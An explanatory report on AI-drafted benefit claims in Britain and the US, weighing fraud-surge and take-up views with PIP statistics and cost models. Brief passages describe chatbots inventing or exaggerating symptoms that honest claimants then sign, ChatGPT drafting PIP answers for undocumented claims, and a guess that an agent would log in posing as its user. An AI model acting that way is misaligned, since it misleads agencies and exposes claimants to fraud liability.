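# Automated benefit applications, fraud surges, and whether claimants and agencies face an arms race

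## How benefit claims are made and checked, and what AI changes

Governments pay benefits to people who are disabled, out of work, ill, old or poor, and most programmes pay only those who apply. The claimant is the person who applies or appeals against a refusal, and the agency is the public body that decides and pays. Applying takes effort and some entitled people never do it, so specialists track take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit. AI has made applying easier. A chatbot can draft a claim or an appeal in minutes, and consumers can use AI agents, programs that can open a website and fill in the form.

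People disagree about what will follow. One view is that weak and dishonest claims will multiply, agencies will toughen their checks, and claimants' tools will then adapt. Another is that AI will mainly lead entitled people who had not applied before to do so. A third is that claimants' honesty matters little, because agencies have limited staff and will struggle with the extra work either way. Much depends on the evidence an agency uses to decide a claim, since AI makes some kinds much easier to produce and leaves others unchanged.

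### One claim from start to finish

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is the main benefit in England and Wales for working-age adults whose disability or illness makes daily life harder. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it. About 4 million people were entitled to it in April 2026, according to the interim report of the Timms Review, a government review of the benefit. It pays between £30.30 and £194.60 a week in 2026–27, based on the rates in Which?'s *What is Personal Independence Payment (PIP)?*. Income does not affect the award, which depends on how far a condition limits activities such as cooking, washing and getting about. No employer, bank or tax office keeps a record of those limits, so the DWP has to rely on the claimant's own account and any evidence from doctors and assessors.

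A claim begins before the DWP knows about it, when somebody finds out that PIP exists and works out that they might qualify. They then usually phone to apply. The government's guide, *Personal Independence Payment (PIP)*, lists what the caller needs, including a date of birth, a National Insurance number, bank details and the name of a doctor. Details like these help with identity proofing, which means checking that the applicant exists and is who they say they are. A relative can make the call, but the claimant has to be with them. In some areas people can apply entirely online instead.

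After the call, the DWP sends a form titled "How your disability affects you", which the claimant has a month to return. Most of the form is the claimant's own description of their difficulties. *How to claim Personal Independence Payments (PIP)*, a guide from the learning disability charity Mencap, suggests adding prescription lists, care plans or information from a doctor. It explains that if the DWP still needs more information, a health professional questions the claimant and writes a report. A full and well-documented form may therefore make this assessment unnecessary.

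Most new claims fail. The advice site Benefits and Work, summarising DWP figures in *PIP assessments continue to get tougher*, gives a success rate of 37% for the quarter to April 2026, and 44% for claims that reached an assessment. A decision took 18 weeks. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the DWP to look again, which is called mandatory reconsideration. The median wait for this was 79 days in January 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. The claimant can then appeal to a tribunal independent of the DWP, which can question them directly. Claimants can request reconsideration by phone, but an appeal needs written reasons, which again puts people who write badly or cannot face writing at a disadvantage.

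American disability claims follow a similar order but involve far more paperwork. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), a Social Security Administration field office takes the claim, state examiners make the first decision and the first review, and a judge hears the next appeal. Medical records are central, and one person's can exceed 1,000 pages. The agency's inspector general estimates that it spends half a billion dollars a year collecting medical evidence. Some claimants have almost no records because they lacked insurance or were homeless. Fluent writing probably matters less here than on a PIP form, but judgement still matters a great deal, and for many years some judges granted 10% of the claims before them while others granted 90%.

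When a benefit depends on earnings or a lost job, the agency has more to check a claim against. It can compare the claim with records from employers, banks or tax offices, which is called data matching. An agency can also pay on the claimant's own statement without outside proof, which is called self-certification. This gets money out quickly but offers little protection against people willing to lie.

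### Fraud, error and weak claims

Identity fraud means claiming under a stolen or invented identity. The details on the form may be plausible, and may even be true of the person whose identity was stolen, so reading the form more closely will not help much, but identity proofing might. In eligibility fraud, the claimant is real but knowingly gives false facts in order to qualify, for instance by hiding a job or forging a doctor's letter. Identity proofing does not detect this, so the agency needs a record, a witness or an examination that contradicts the claim.

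Honest error covers mistakes made without intent to deceive. Claimants misread questions or forget to report changes, and officials make mistakes too. AI adds a new source of error because language models sometimes invent things. For example, a chatbot might draft an answer that mentions a symptom the claimant does not have. Signing the form without noticing is an honest error, while noticing and leaving the symptom in is eligibility fraud, but the agency receives the same form either way.

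A questionable claim is one that is weak, exaggerated or unsupported by evidence, whether or not it is dishonest. The category deliberately overlaps with the others because an agency often knows that the evidence is thin long before it knows why. Many questionable claims are lawful. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) gives the example of "vexatious litigants", people who file large numbers of meritless court claims, each of which they have a right to file. A claim can also be refused without being questionable, for example when a person with a serious illness falls just short of the PIP threshold or fails to return the form in time. A false positive is an honest claim that a check flags as suspect.

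False billing by service providers, such as a clinic charging a public health programme for treatment it never gave, is a different problem. The clinic is not applying for a benefit, so making applications easier for claimants has little effect on its billing.

### What applying costs, and which costs AI removes

Friction is the time, effort, knowledge and stress that applying costs a claimant. Scholars call it administrative burden, and many of them follow Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, who in 2015 divided it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Schmitz and colleagues match each kind with the functions of AI agents that could reduce it. Applied to a disability claim, their scheme looks roughly like this:

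| Friction | In a disability claim | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning costs | Discovering that the benefit exists; understanding the rules; guessing whether one qualifies | Search for entitlements; put rules into plain language; compare a person's details with them |
| Compliance costs | Writing the answers; finding medical letters; using the website; meeting the deadline | Draft text; retrieve and attach documents; operate the website; track dates |
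| Psychological costs | Explaining one's condition again and again; waiting without news; coping with a refusal | Keep the history of the case; check progress; handle follow-up messages and calls |

The last row is somewhat overstated, at least for PIP. Claimants still have to tell the software about the worst parts of their lives, and may still have to repeat them to an assessor.

A simple model connects friction with the number of claims. Let $B$ be what the benefit is worth to someone, $p$ their own estimate of the chance of getting it, and $c$ the cost of applying, with stress and effort converted into money. The person applies if $pB > c$, or $p > c/B$. The standard rate for help with daily living in PIP is £76.70 a week, or just under £4,000 a year. Counting only the first year, someone for whom applying costs the equivalent of £400 would apply only if they put their chance above about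 10%. If software cuts the cost to £40, that threshold falls to about 1%.

Easier applications may bring in weak claims, but they can also bring in strong ones, because $c$ varies from person to person. Someone may be certain to qualify but so exhausted by illness that the process would cost them the equivalent of £5,000. That person also stays away until help makes applying easier. Economists call both kinds of claim marginal, meaning that they happen only because applying became easier. The model allows for both but doesn't show which is more common. It is also only a rough guide to any one person's behaviour. Schmitz and colleagues note that stigma and psychological obstacles shape individual choices, and they defend the model mainly as a description of whole populations.

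AI can also increase what people can expect to gain from applying. A better-organised application may be more likely to succeed, and a tool that finds every relevant document may secure a higher award. An agency would then see changes even in claims from people who would have applied without AI.

### What claimants' tools could do at the end of 2026

Drafting is the established use of AI among claimants. A claimant can paste a refusal letter into a chatbot, describe what is wrong with it and get back a structured appeal that cites the relevant rules, correctly or not. Because the claimant copies the text into a form and sends it, the chatbot needs no connection to the agency, and the method works wherever an agency accepts free text.

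A chatbot can help word an email, while an AI agent can in theory read the incoming message, work out a reply and send it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Meta launched one such agent, Muse, for American adults on 8 September 2026. It runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms and use passwords the user has stored, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can also connect to a user's health information (Albergotti, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*). Muse has a free tier and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month (Axios, 2026, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*). Email, health data, a browser and form-filling are most of what a disability claim needs, although Muse wasn't designed as a benefits tool.

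OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, agents that carry out multi-step tasks in apps the user gives them access to. At launch, they were available only on more expensive plans, and not in Britain or the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to both regions and to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). By then Dots could browse, send email and make purchases. British claimants have therefore had access to Dots for only days.

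Both products ask the user before taking sensitive actions. Meta's examples are sending an email and making a purchase, while those for Dots include changing a password and permanently deleting data. Neither set of published examples includes submitting a form to a government agency. Dots users can write their own rule requiring approval, which would be sensible for a benefit claim because the claimant is responsible for false statements.

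In *User research with AI Agents to disprove a hypothesis*, the digital services specialist Loosemore (2026) asked Muse and several rival agents whom to notify in eight fictional house moves, then compared their advice with reference answers. Even agents on the cheapest models did well enough from web search and training that Loosemore dropped the idea of building them a special directory of services. The trial was small, and another AI model did the marking, but it is decent evidence that agents can take over the work of learning how to deal with government. It does not show whether they could file a claim.

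Signing in may be the harder part. According to an answer Loosemore got from one of the agents, the designers of GOV.UK One Login, the British government's shared sign-in system, had not planned for delegated authority, meaning one party acting openly for another. That answer is not the best evidence, since it came from an AI product. Loosemore guessed that Muse would log in and pretend to be its user.

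AI lowers the price of help that claimants have long received from other people. Relatives and advisers have always filled in forms, and claims management companies have long submitted templated claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds. *Designing for delegation*, by Ad Hoc, a company that works on digital public services, compares AI agents with the human "expeditors" whom people hire to get paperwork through an office.

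So far, AI seems to help mostly with writing. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases of possible "agentic flooding", their term for AI-enabled surges in the number or complexity of requests that strain a public service. In nearly all of them, people used AI to write and did the rest by hand. But the study's volume figures end in 2025, before Muse and Dots existed. Officials could also be missing some of the agents already at work, because a short online form looks the same whoever typed it, while a long legal letter from a chatbot is easy to spot.

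### What would count as an arms race

An arms race is a series of moves in which each side's response raises the other's effort and neither gains a lasting advantage. Applicants change their methods because of a check, and the agency changes the check because of the new methods, more than once. Effort also has to rise on both sides. If AI makes claims take almost no effort to produce while the agency's workload doubles, the agency has a serious capacity problem, not an arms race. Finally, the gains have to be temporary, so that the share of false claims getting through falls after each new check and then climbs back.

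Suppose an agency starts requiring a doctor's letter, and forgers respond with letters written by AI. The agency then confirms every letter with the doctor's office, and the forgeries stop working. A surge that ends with one effective fix is not an arms race, however alarming it looked. It would begin to be one if the forgers set up fake doctors' offices to answer the calls, the agency built a register of real offices, and the forgers found a way into the register, with each round requiring more from both sides than the last.

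Schmitz and colleagues report that people in Brazil have tried to obtain disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and that the government has introduced AI tools to detect them. To call this an arms race, we would need to know what the forgers did next, what it cost them, and whether the detection tools kept working.

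## The view that cheap applications will bring questionable claims

People who expect a wave of questionable claims need not think that claimants are becoming less honest. If people weigh the likely gain from applying against the effort, as in the simple model described earlier, a chatbot that does most of the writing can make it worthwhile to apply even with a slim chance of success.

### The price of a long shot

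PIP's standard daily living rate was £73.90 a week until April 2026, or about £3,843 a year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) used a similar figure, £3,850, for what most people would lose if tighter rules ended their entitlement to this part of PIP. Suppose, for illustration, that the form takes 15 hours and the claimant values an hour at £13. That time is worth £195, so applying is worthwhile for anyone who puts their chance of an award above 195/3,843, or 5.1%. If a chatbot cuts the work to one hour, the time is worth £13 and the threshold drops to about 0.3%. If the award lasts for three years, the thresholds are 1.7% and 0.1%.

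The fall is proportionally smaller if we count the whole process, because a chatbot can't attend the assessment for the claimant. If the phone call and the assessment take another five hours, the total drops from 20 hours to six, and the one-year threshold drops from 6.8% to 2.0%.

The number of extra claims depends on how many people are between the old threshold and the new one, which is unknown. As an invented example, if there were 200,000 such people a year and 2% of them succeeded, the DWP would make 4,000 extra awards, costing about £15 million a year, and turn down 196,000 people. *Sickfluencers* (2026), an anonymous web page that draws on official statistics, puts PIP spending at £25.8 billion and new claims at 2,100 a day. The extra awards would therefore barely affect spending, but new claims would rise by about a quarter. Spending would rise a lot only if weak claims also became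 more likely to succeed. If 20% of the same people succeeded, the extra awards would cost about £154 million a year.

Not everyone who applies only because the form is quicker is making a weak claim, because people may badly misjudge their chances. Someone who has heard that most PIP claims fail might put their chance at 3% even though an assessor would give them a full award. That person would apply if the form took one hour but not if it took 15.

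Besides the time a claim takes, the risk of prosecution deters people from lying. If the chance of prosecution is 1% and a claimant would pay £20,000 to avoid being prosecuted, the expected cost is £200, which is more than the 15 hours of form-filling are worth. Shame could matter more. The table adds these invented costs to the earlier example, for a one-year award.

| Illustrative case | Cost of applying | Chance of success needed |
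|---|---|---|
| 15 hours of form-filling | £195 | 5.1% |
| One hour with a chatbot | £13 | 0.3% |
| One hour, plus a 1% risk of a £20,000 penalty | £213 | 5.5% |
| One hour, plus stigma worth £500 | £513 | 13.3% |

Penalties deter only people who know they are lying. Someone who describes real but mild difficulties and hopes to qualify has little reason to fear prosecution. Stigma also affects honest people, perhaps more than dishonest ones. Disability News Service's *Instagram, Facebook and TikTok fail to act on animations spreading hate* (2026) describes online cartoons that mock PIP claimants as cheats. Disability News Service's *Disabled people who rely on PIP face 'constant fear'* (2026) covers claimants who worry that they could lose their benefits if they are physically active. A chatbot does little to reduce this stigma or fear, so it probably reduces the overall burden of claiming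 by less than it reduces the time spent filling in forms.

### Policy Exchange's "grey area"

In March 2026, the centre-right think tank Policy Exchange published a detailed version of the argument in *Sickfluencers and AI*, by Lyon and Alencar. The paper divides people into four groups. Some are clearly entitled and get appropriate support. Others are entitled, but the system's complexity keeps them out. A third group commits deliberate fraud. The rest fall into a "grey area", with genuine difficulties that may or may not justify the level or type of support on offer. Lyon and Alencar think short-term or non-financial help might suit some of them better.

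They describe this last group as uncertain rather than dishonest. Some of their supporters went further. Robert Jenrick, Reform UK's shadow chancellor, wrote in an endorsement that people are "gaming the system". Lyon and Alencar themselves conclude that technology has enlarged the grey area without making dishonesty the norm.

They argue that governments wrote fairly broad criteria when fewer people knew about the benefits and applying took considerable effort. That effort kept the number of claims down, so the criteria didn't have to limit them alone. Online advice and AI have since removed much of the effort for people who use them, so limiting claims now depends more on the broad criteria. This is probably the strongest part of the case, because it doesn't depend on anyone cheating.

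Lyon and Alencar looked at Facebook groups with thousands of active members, where most posts asked for help with forms, describing symptoms or working out what to claim. Some replies told people to "lay it on thick" and not to play down how often they had symptoms. The second piece of advice is sound, since understating a condition also misleads the DWP, but the first encourages exaggeration.

They also watched videos by "sickfluencers", as the press calls online creators who discuss health conditions and benefits. One TikTok video giving example PIP answers for mental health had 268,300 views. People usually have to look for a Facebook group, but video platforms also show clips to viewers who may never have thought of themselves as ill. A video could therefore persuade somebody that a claim might succeed, and a chatbot could then make applying easy.

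### Better wording and false wording

Wording matters a great deal in PIP claims because awards depend on points. The assessment covers ten daily living activities and two mobility activities, and the DWP publishes the descriptions that earn points for each. For daily living, eight points bring the standard rate and 12 bring the enhanced rate. Seven bring nothing, so one more point can be worth thousands of pounds a year.

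Lyon and Alencar use budgeting as an example. A person who needs prompting or help with complex budgeting decisions gets two points, and one who needs it even for simple decisions gets four. Somebody with ADHD who writes only that they are terrible with money gives the assessor little to score. A chatbot familiar with the descriptions could ask whether their partner has to remind them about bills or explain the household budget, and then put the answer on the form. If the partner does, the new answer is more useful and just as honest, but a false answer would read exactly the same. An agency that treats fluent answers as suspicious will therefore flag many honest people who took good advice.

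*'Sickfluencer' helping Britons obtain disability benefits fighting claims she's 'hacking the system'* (Partridge, 2026) reports a reply from Sara Middleton, one of the creators the press calls "sickfluencers". Middleton says she teaches people to communicate their circumstances, and that nobody can cheat with key phrases because PIP requires diagnosis letters, consultants' reports and test results. Her distinction between explaining and cheating is fair, but she is too confident in the paperwork, because the DWP does not demand medical evidence for every claim. Lyon and Alencar want the DWP to start doing so.

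After seeing group members recommend ChatGPT to one another for draft answers, Lyon and Alencar tested it themselves. It supplied model answers even when the applicant made clear that they had no medical evidence. This is decent evidence that the chatbot does not screen out poorly documented claims, but much weaker evidence that it helps people make false ones, because someone on a long waiting list can be seriously ill and have no documents yet. A better test would be to tell the chatbot that the applicant does not have the claimed difficulty, then have trained assessors score the draft.

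Honest applicants may sign a chatbot's exaggeration without noticing it. Hughes (2026) makes a similar complaint about insurance claims in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*.

### The feedback loop

Lyon and Alencar think that growth in claims leads to further growth. As more people hear about a benefit, more apply. Online groups then come to treat a broader idea of eligibility as normal, chatbots learn it from their training data, and still more people conclude that they qualify. They think forum users, influencers and chatbots rarely interrupt this process because all of them try to help the person asking.

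Each link is plausible, but their evidence for the whole loop is mostly that numbers have risen. About 1.5 million people receive PIP for mental health conditions, over 100,000 more than a year earlier. Much of the wider growth began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. By their own figures, the share of working-age adults with a disability rose from 16% to 19% between 2013–14 and 2019–20. The IFS's *Do disability benefit claims rise when other benefits are cut?* examined four cuts to non-health benefits and found that each led to more disability claims. Some people may therefore be applying because they lost other support, regardless of what they have seen on TikTok.

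The loop could also weaken by itself. Most new PIP claims fail, and people who hear about refusals may become less hopeful about their own chances. Online groups may make success look more common than it is, but counting their views and members won't show whether they do.

More basically, Lyon and Alencar didn't measure whether the advice they found affected awards. They didn't follow people from watching a video or using a chatbot to a decision on their claim, or compare coached claims with similar uncoached ones. Their examples show that the advice exists and that many people see it, but the awards might have been the same without it. The closest their report comes to a measurement is a DWP trial of online PIP applications, which tested an easier way to apply rather than AI.

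Official figures don't show a surge in fraud either. In June 2026 the DWP minister Andrew Western put fraud and error across the benefits system at 3.2%, down from a peak of 4.3% in 2021–22, according to Westminster Brief's *Social Security* (2026). *Sickfluencers* gives the DWP's estimate of fraud as 0.4% of PIP spending in 2024–25. These figures count against the idea that lying has become widespread, but they are less useful for measuring generous descriptions of real difficulties, because an award based on one will probably count as neither fraud nor error if the assessor accepts it.

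### People who profit from applications

A small saving on each claim matters far more to a firm that can file thousands than to a claimant who files one. The incentive to file weak claims is strongest for firms that take a share of the award. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm keeps 25% of the first year's payments, or about £961, and spends £100 of staff time on each claim. It breaks even if 10.4% of its claims succeed, so it has good reason to turn weak cases away. If software cuts the cost to £2 a claim, the firm breaks even if about 0.2% succeed. Checking whether a client has a real case may then cost more than filing a hopeless claim.

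The client has little reason not to file a weak claim, because they pay the firm only if they win. The agency bears almost the entire cost of a hopeless claim. Promoters of the Employee Retention Credit, an American pandemic tax credit for employers, had a similar incentive because many of them charged a share of the refund.

There is little evidence of this business model in PIP so far. Lyon and Alencar mention private companies that charge for help with the form, and *Sickfluencers* describes a creator who sells PDF guides and a consultant who offers paid sessions and advertises more than 150 successful cases. These fees affect the client's decision differently, because a client who pays £150 whatever the outcome needs a chance of success about four percentage points higher to make applying worthwhile. The fee therefore deters some people who are unlikely to succeed. Chatbots may even shrink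 this trade, since people can use them to get much of the same help for free.

Lyon and Alencar's best examples of commercial influence come from Access to Work, a separate scheme that pays for equipment and support for disabled people in work. Applicants can say what they think would help them and don't need a formal diagnosis. In a video guide with example answers, a company called FLOWN mentioned that the scheme had a limit of £500 per recommendation and that three years' membership of FLOWN cost £495. Another creator advised applicants to use the final free-text box to ask for an app she had founded.

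These sellers don't take a cut of the award, but they gain when an application for their product succeeds. The Access to Work form has changed since FLOWN made its video, but it still has open-ended sections. A seller could now offer a chatbot that writes a personal justification for each applicant. These justifications would be harder to spot than hundreds of copies of the same example answer. This is a guess based on the sellers' incentive, and Lyon and Alencar did not observe it.

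### The proposed remedies

Lyon and Alencar accept that people will keep using AI and say the government should not withhold information about benefits. They want decisions to depend less on how well a claimant fills in a form. Every PIP claim would need medical evidence, and a mental health claim would normally need a formal diagnosis. People still waiting for a diagnosis could get temporary support if they had other evidence, such as proof of treatment or a referral to a specialist. Assessments would be face to face by default, but the DWP could skip them if the existing evidence was complete and uncontested. The DWP would also rewrite its forms regularly so that applicants could not rely on familiar model answers.

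The medical requirement addresses the problem directly, because a chatbot cannot honestly supply a doctor's evidence. But it could also shut out the entitled people whom Lyon and Alencar say the system already fails. Citizens Advice's *Burdens of proof*, which predates their report, urges the government not to increase requirements for medical evidence or formal diagnoses. The charity's clients face long waits, charges for evidence and confusion about the rules, and the documents they get may not show how their condition affects what they can do, which is what PIP measures. Researchers quoted in Disability Rights UK's *More than money*, which also predates the report, say that claimants already find evidence demands burdensome and stressful, and that a simpler process could help people in need.

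Face-to-face assessment restores some of the effort of claiming that AI removes, and it lets an assessor ask questions that the claimant hasn't prepared for. Benefits and Work's *WCA still going in 2031* reports that in-person assessments also lead to more refusals than telephone ones, and attributes £164 million of planned savings to holding more of them. More refusals don't necessarily mean better decisions. Assessors may detect exaggeration more easily in person, or they may misjudge people whose condition varies and who look well that day. Travelling to an assessment is also hardest for people who are very ill, which is why Lyon and Alencar would allow exceptions.

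Regular changes to the form look like the weakest remedy. A chatbot can work from a new form on the day the DWP publishes it, and *Sickfluencers* predicts that online creators will adapt to any rule change within a week. The DWP would have to design and test each version, and people who apply without AI would have to learn it.

Lyon and Alencar also suggest replacing some cash with specific equipment or services, which they think would be harder to exploit with AI. This makes sense in principle, because a stairlift is worth little to someone who can climb stairs easily. However, Access to Work already pays for specific items and services, and their clearest examples of people tailoring applications to get more come from that scheme.

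The DWP responded to the report by pointing to tougher fraud enforcement and its existing plan to hold 30% of assessments face to face, according to a news summary, Particle.news' *Think Tank Says 'Sickfluencers' and AI Are Skewing UK Disability Claims*. The share was about 6% in 2024, and the plan would still not make face-to-face assessments the default. A week after the report came out, Western answered a parliamentary question about online content that encourages fraudulent claims. He said that the DWP monitors social media and that fraud offences can carry up to 10 years in prison, as Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records. His examples of offences included supplying material online while knowing or intending that it will be used for fraud, which would not cover ordinary advice about how to fill in a form.

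The final report of the Timms Review, in November 2026, recommended a simpler PIP form and clearer guidance on what evidence to send, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026). It also called for more capacity for face-to-face assessments, though it recommended that the DWP use the right method for each person. The government plans to publish a White Paper in the new year.

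## The view that the main effect is access for people already entitled

PIP awards points for difficulty with activities such as cooking and washing. On this view, it is meant for everyone with enough points, including people who can't face the form. A chatbot that helps them claim therefore does what the law intended, and a rise in claims is mostly good news. Lyon and Alencar partly agree, since one of their four groups consists of entitled people kept out by the complexity of the process. The dispute is about whether AI will bring in more of these people or more people whose entitlement is unclear.

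The idea has official support in Britain. A parliamentary committee asked the DWP for a strategy on take-up in England by the end of 2025, and the Secretary of State called it a "scandal" that so many pensioners miss out on Pension Credit, according to Age UK's *Can combining Pension Credit and Housing Benefit help tackle pensioner poverty?*. The Timms Review's final report proposed a single online system for PIP where claimants could upload evidence, with a paper option and help from an independent person such as a charity worker, according to Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026).

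The disability charity Scope surveyed 466 members of its research panel in early 2026 for its *Futureproofing benefits report*. Of those who had been through a PIP assessment, 85% did not agree that the benefit was easy and simple to apply for. People who join a campaigning charity's panel may be unhappier than other claimants, so the individual accounts are probably more useful than the percentage. One woman could not write in the booklet because of her rheumatoid arthritis, and her answers ran to 120 pages. A man with multiple sclerosis had help from his former specialist nurse, who put his answers into "language an assessor could understand". Most claimants have no nurse to ask, but a chatbot can give them some of the same help.

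### How many entitled people miss out

Pension Credit tops up the income of poorer pensioners to a minimum, which Age UK gives as £11,809 a year for a single person. In 2023–24, 38% of entitled families did not receive it and missed an average of £2,600 a year, according to Age UK's *1.1 million women pensioners live in poverty*. The charity puts the total at £2.1 billion. IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees miss out* gives the DWP's upper estimates of 910,000 families and £2.5 billion. A minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Pensioners* (2026) refers to a newer release, for 2024–25.

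*Income-related benefits* (2024) explains that the DWP's estimates draw on the Family Resources Survey, a household survey. Analysts work out who was entitled on the day of the interview and how many of them received the benefit. The result depends on honest and complete answers, so a pensioner who forgets to mention a savings account may look entitled when they are not. *Analysis of households potentially eligible for Pension Credit* instead uses administrative records and looks at entitlement over a whole year. It finds more entitled households, partly because someone who qualifies for only a few months can still count.

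Some people who do claim also receive too little. About one in ten Pension Credit claimants missed part of their entitlement in 2024–25, losing around £700 each, according to Workplace Journal's *One in 10 pension credit claimants miss out on entitlement* (2025). Most were underpaid because they had not given accurate or up-to-date information. A tool that reminded them to report a fall in income could help without adding new claims.

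Take-up is higher in two large American programmes. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that 88% of eligible people received food stamps, now called SNAP, in the 2022 fiscal year. It compares the number of recipients in its records with the number of people who appear eligible in a national household survey. The Internal Revenue Service, which matches survey answers with tax records, estimates that about four in five eligible workers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. They claim it on their tax returns, which software has helped people complete for decades. Many of those who miss out don't file a return, so they never use the software.

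Something similar may be true of Pension Credit. If a pensioner values an hour at £13, as in the earlier PIP example, £2,600 is worth 200 hours of form-filling, which is longer than any form takes. So most of the people missing out must not know about the benefit, wrongly think they don't qualify, or dislike the idea of claiming. A chatbot can correct a mistaken belief, but only if the person asks.

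The evidence is much thinner for disability benefits. The DWP's take-up estimates for 2023–24 cover only Pension Credit and pensioners' Housing Benefit, according to *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025). The department says in *Income-related benefits* that it cannot currently estimate take-up of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) has no estimate for disability benefits either, because cases were still moving from the DWP to Scotland's own agency.

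Nobody can say with much confidence how many entitled people are missing out on PIP. The number would be harder to estimate than for Pension Credit, because entitlement to PIP doesn't depend on income or savings that analysts can look up. This is a problem for the access view, because its best numbers come from benefits where the facts are mostly financial and good writing matters little, while a chatbot's help with writing could matter most for PIP.

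### The appeals that people never make

Advocates of easier access also cite the success rate of appeals. In April to June 2026, tribunals changed the DWP's decision in the claimant's favour in 67% of PIP hearings and 45% of Universal Credit hearings, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Yet few people reach a hearing. If many of the others would also have won, a tool that drafts appeals could get them money they were already owed.

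*Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* reports outcomes for claimants from assessment to tribunal. The table covers decisions from January 2021 to December 2025, with reconsiderations and appeals up to March 2026. An award review is a later check on someone who already receives PIP.

| Stage | First decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
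| Decisions that led to a request for reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals in which the DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
| All decisions that led to an appeal | 7% | 4% |
| All decisions that a hearing overturned | 3% | 1% |

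The DWP changed the award in 26% of the PIP reconsiderations it completed in the quarter to April 2026. That figure includes reconsiderations of refusals made before an assessment, some of which were for failing to return the form on time, a mistake that a reminder might prevent.

The 65% success rate cannot be applied to everyone the DWP turned down, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Someone with a strong case has more reason to continue, and an adviser with limited time will tend to choose the clients most likely to win. Some appeals also come from people who already have an award and want a higher one. The department refused about 1.7 million people after a first assessment in those five years, but it would be wrong to infer from the appeal rate that about 1.1 million of those refusals were mistaken.

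Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the DWP refuses 1,000 people, of whom 200 have strong cases and 800 have weak ones.

| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People refused | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Chance of winning at a hearing | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| People who appeal | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Appeals won | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| People who don't appeal but would have won | 80 | 76 | 156 |

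The tribunal's success rate is 60%, but only 18% of the people who didn't appeal would have won. Even so, there are nearly twice as many missed wins as actual ones. If a chatbot persuaded everybody to appeal, the success rate would drop to 24%, but the number of people winning would almost triple. The tribunal would also have to hear 860 more cases, most of which would fail. We therefore can't judge from the success rate whether AI is helping entitled people or how many of them are missing out.

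Selection also happens after people appeal, because the DWP concedes some cases before the hearing, probably including some of the strongest. A win at the hearing doesn't always mean that the DWP misjudged the evidence it had, since the tribunal may see new documents or get fuller answers from the claimant in person.

DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) provides limited evidence about why some people don't ask for a reconsideration. It reports interviews with 37 claimants, of whom 17 had asked for one and 20 had not. Those who did not ask were often satisfied with their award, emotionally exhausted or convinced that asking would change nothing. Some could not remember the letter explaining how to challenge the decision. Many of those who did ask acted out of frustration, especially if they had scored no points, and some mainly wanted to complain.

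Exhaustion and a forgotten paragraph in a letter have little to do with the strength of a case, so these reasons give the access view some support. But the interviews were too few to show how common each reason is, and the researchers did not follow up with the claimants to see who won.

The same interviews suggest where software could help. Some claimants struggled to print and post evidence, and anxious people found it stressful to request a reconsideration by phone. A chatbot could draft a written request instead and point out the one-month deadline. The government could also abolish mandatory reconsideration, as *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, recommends. Claimants could then appeal directly, and the DWP would review the decision automatically.

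### What the tools have achieved so far

Benefits calculators use a household's details to work out what it could claim. A general chatbot can attempt this too, and can also help with the form, the evidence and the appeal, but a calculator with the rules built in should be more dependable when entitlement depends on arithmetic.

*Missing Out 2025* (2025), by the benefits calculator provider Policy in Practice, includes a figure from the company's partner Nationwide, a British building society. Nationwide said the partnership had uncovered £1.2 million in unclaimed benefits for more than 2,200 people in its first four weeks, or about £545 each. This shows that a financial firm can find people who seem to be missing money, which is useful given how many pensioners would never think to ask. But people may have received less than the amount uncovered, and without a comparison group we can't tell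 how many would have claimed anyway.

A much better test is a randomised trial on American student aid, which Bettinger, Long, Oreopoulos and Sanbonmatsu ran with the tax preparation company H&R Block and published in 2012. For one group, staff used software to copy details from the family's tax return into the federal aid form, then helped with the remaining questions. A second group received information about aid but no help with the form, and a third received neither. Information alone made no difference, but among high school seniors whose families got the full help, 36% completed two years of college within three years, against 28% without it.

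This trial is good evidence that filling in the form for people can matter more than telling them about the money. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a person sat with each family and the software worked from a completed tax return. The families had also come to an office for tax help, so the trial provides little evidence about people whom no service reaches.

Neither the Nationwide figure nor the student aid trial shows whether a chatbot helps entitled people get disability benefits. A direct test would offer the tool to a random half of a group of likely claimants, then compare how many in each half applied, how many received an award and how many of those awards were upheld at a later review. It should also record how many people the tool wrongly discouraged from applying. The DWP's trial of online PIP applications made this kind of comparison, but it tested a new website,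 and its results are more relevant to who applies when applying gets easier.

### Who gets help first, and who gets bad advice

People who are confident online will probably gain first. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 entitled people receive a benefit, and that of the 400 who don't, 100 are confident with AI and 300 are not. If a chatbot brings in 60 of the first group and 30 of the second, take-up improves from 60% to 69%, but two thirds of the gain goes to a quarter of the people who were missing out. Those still without the benefit are harder to reach as a group, because 87% of them are not confident with AI, up from 75%.

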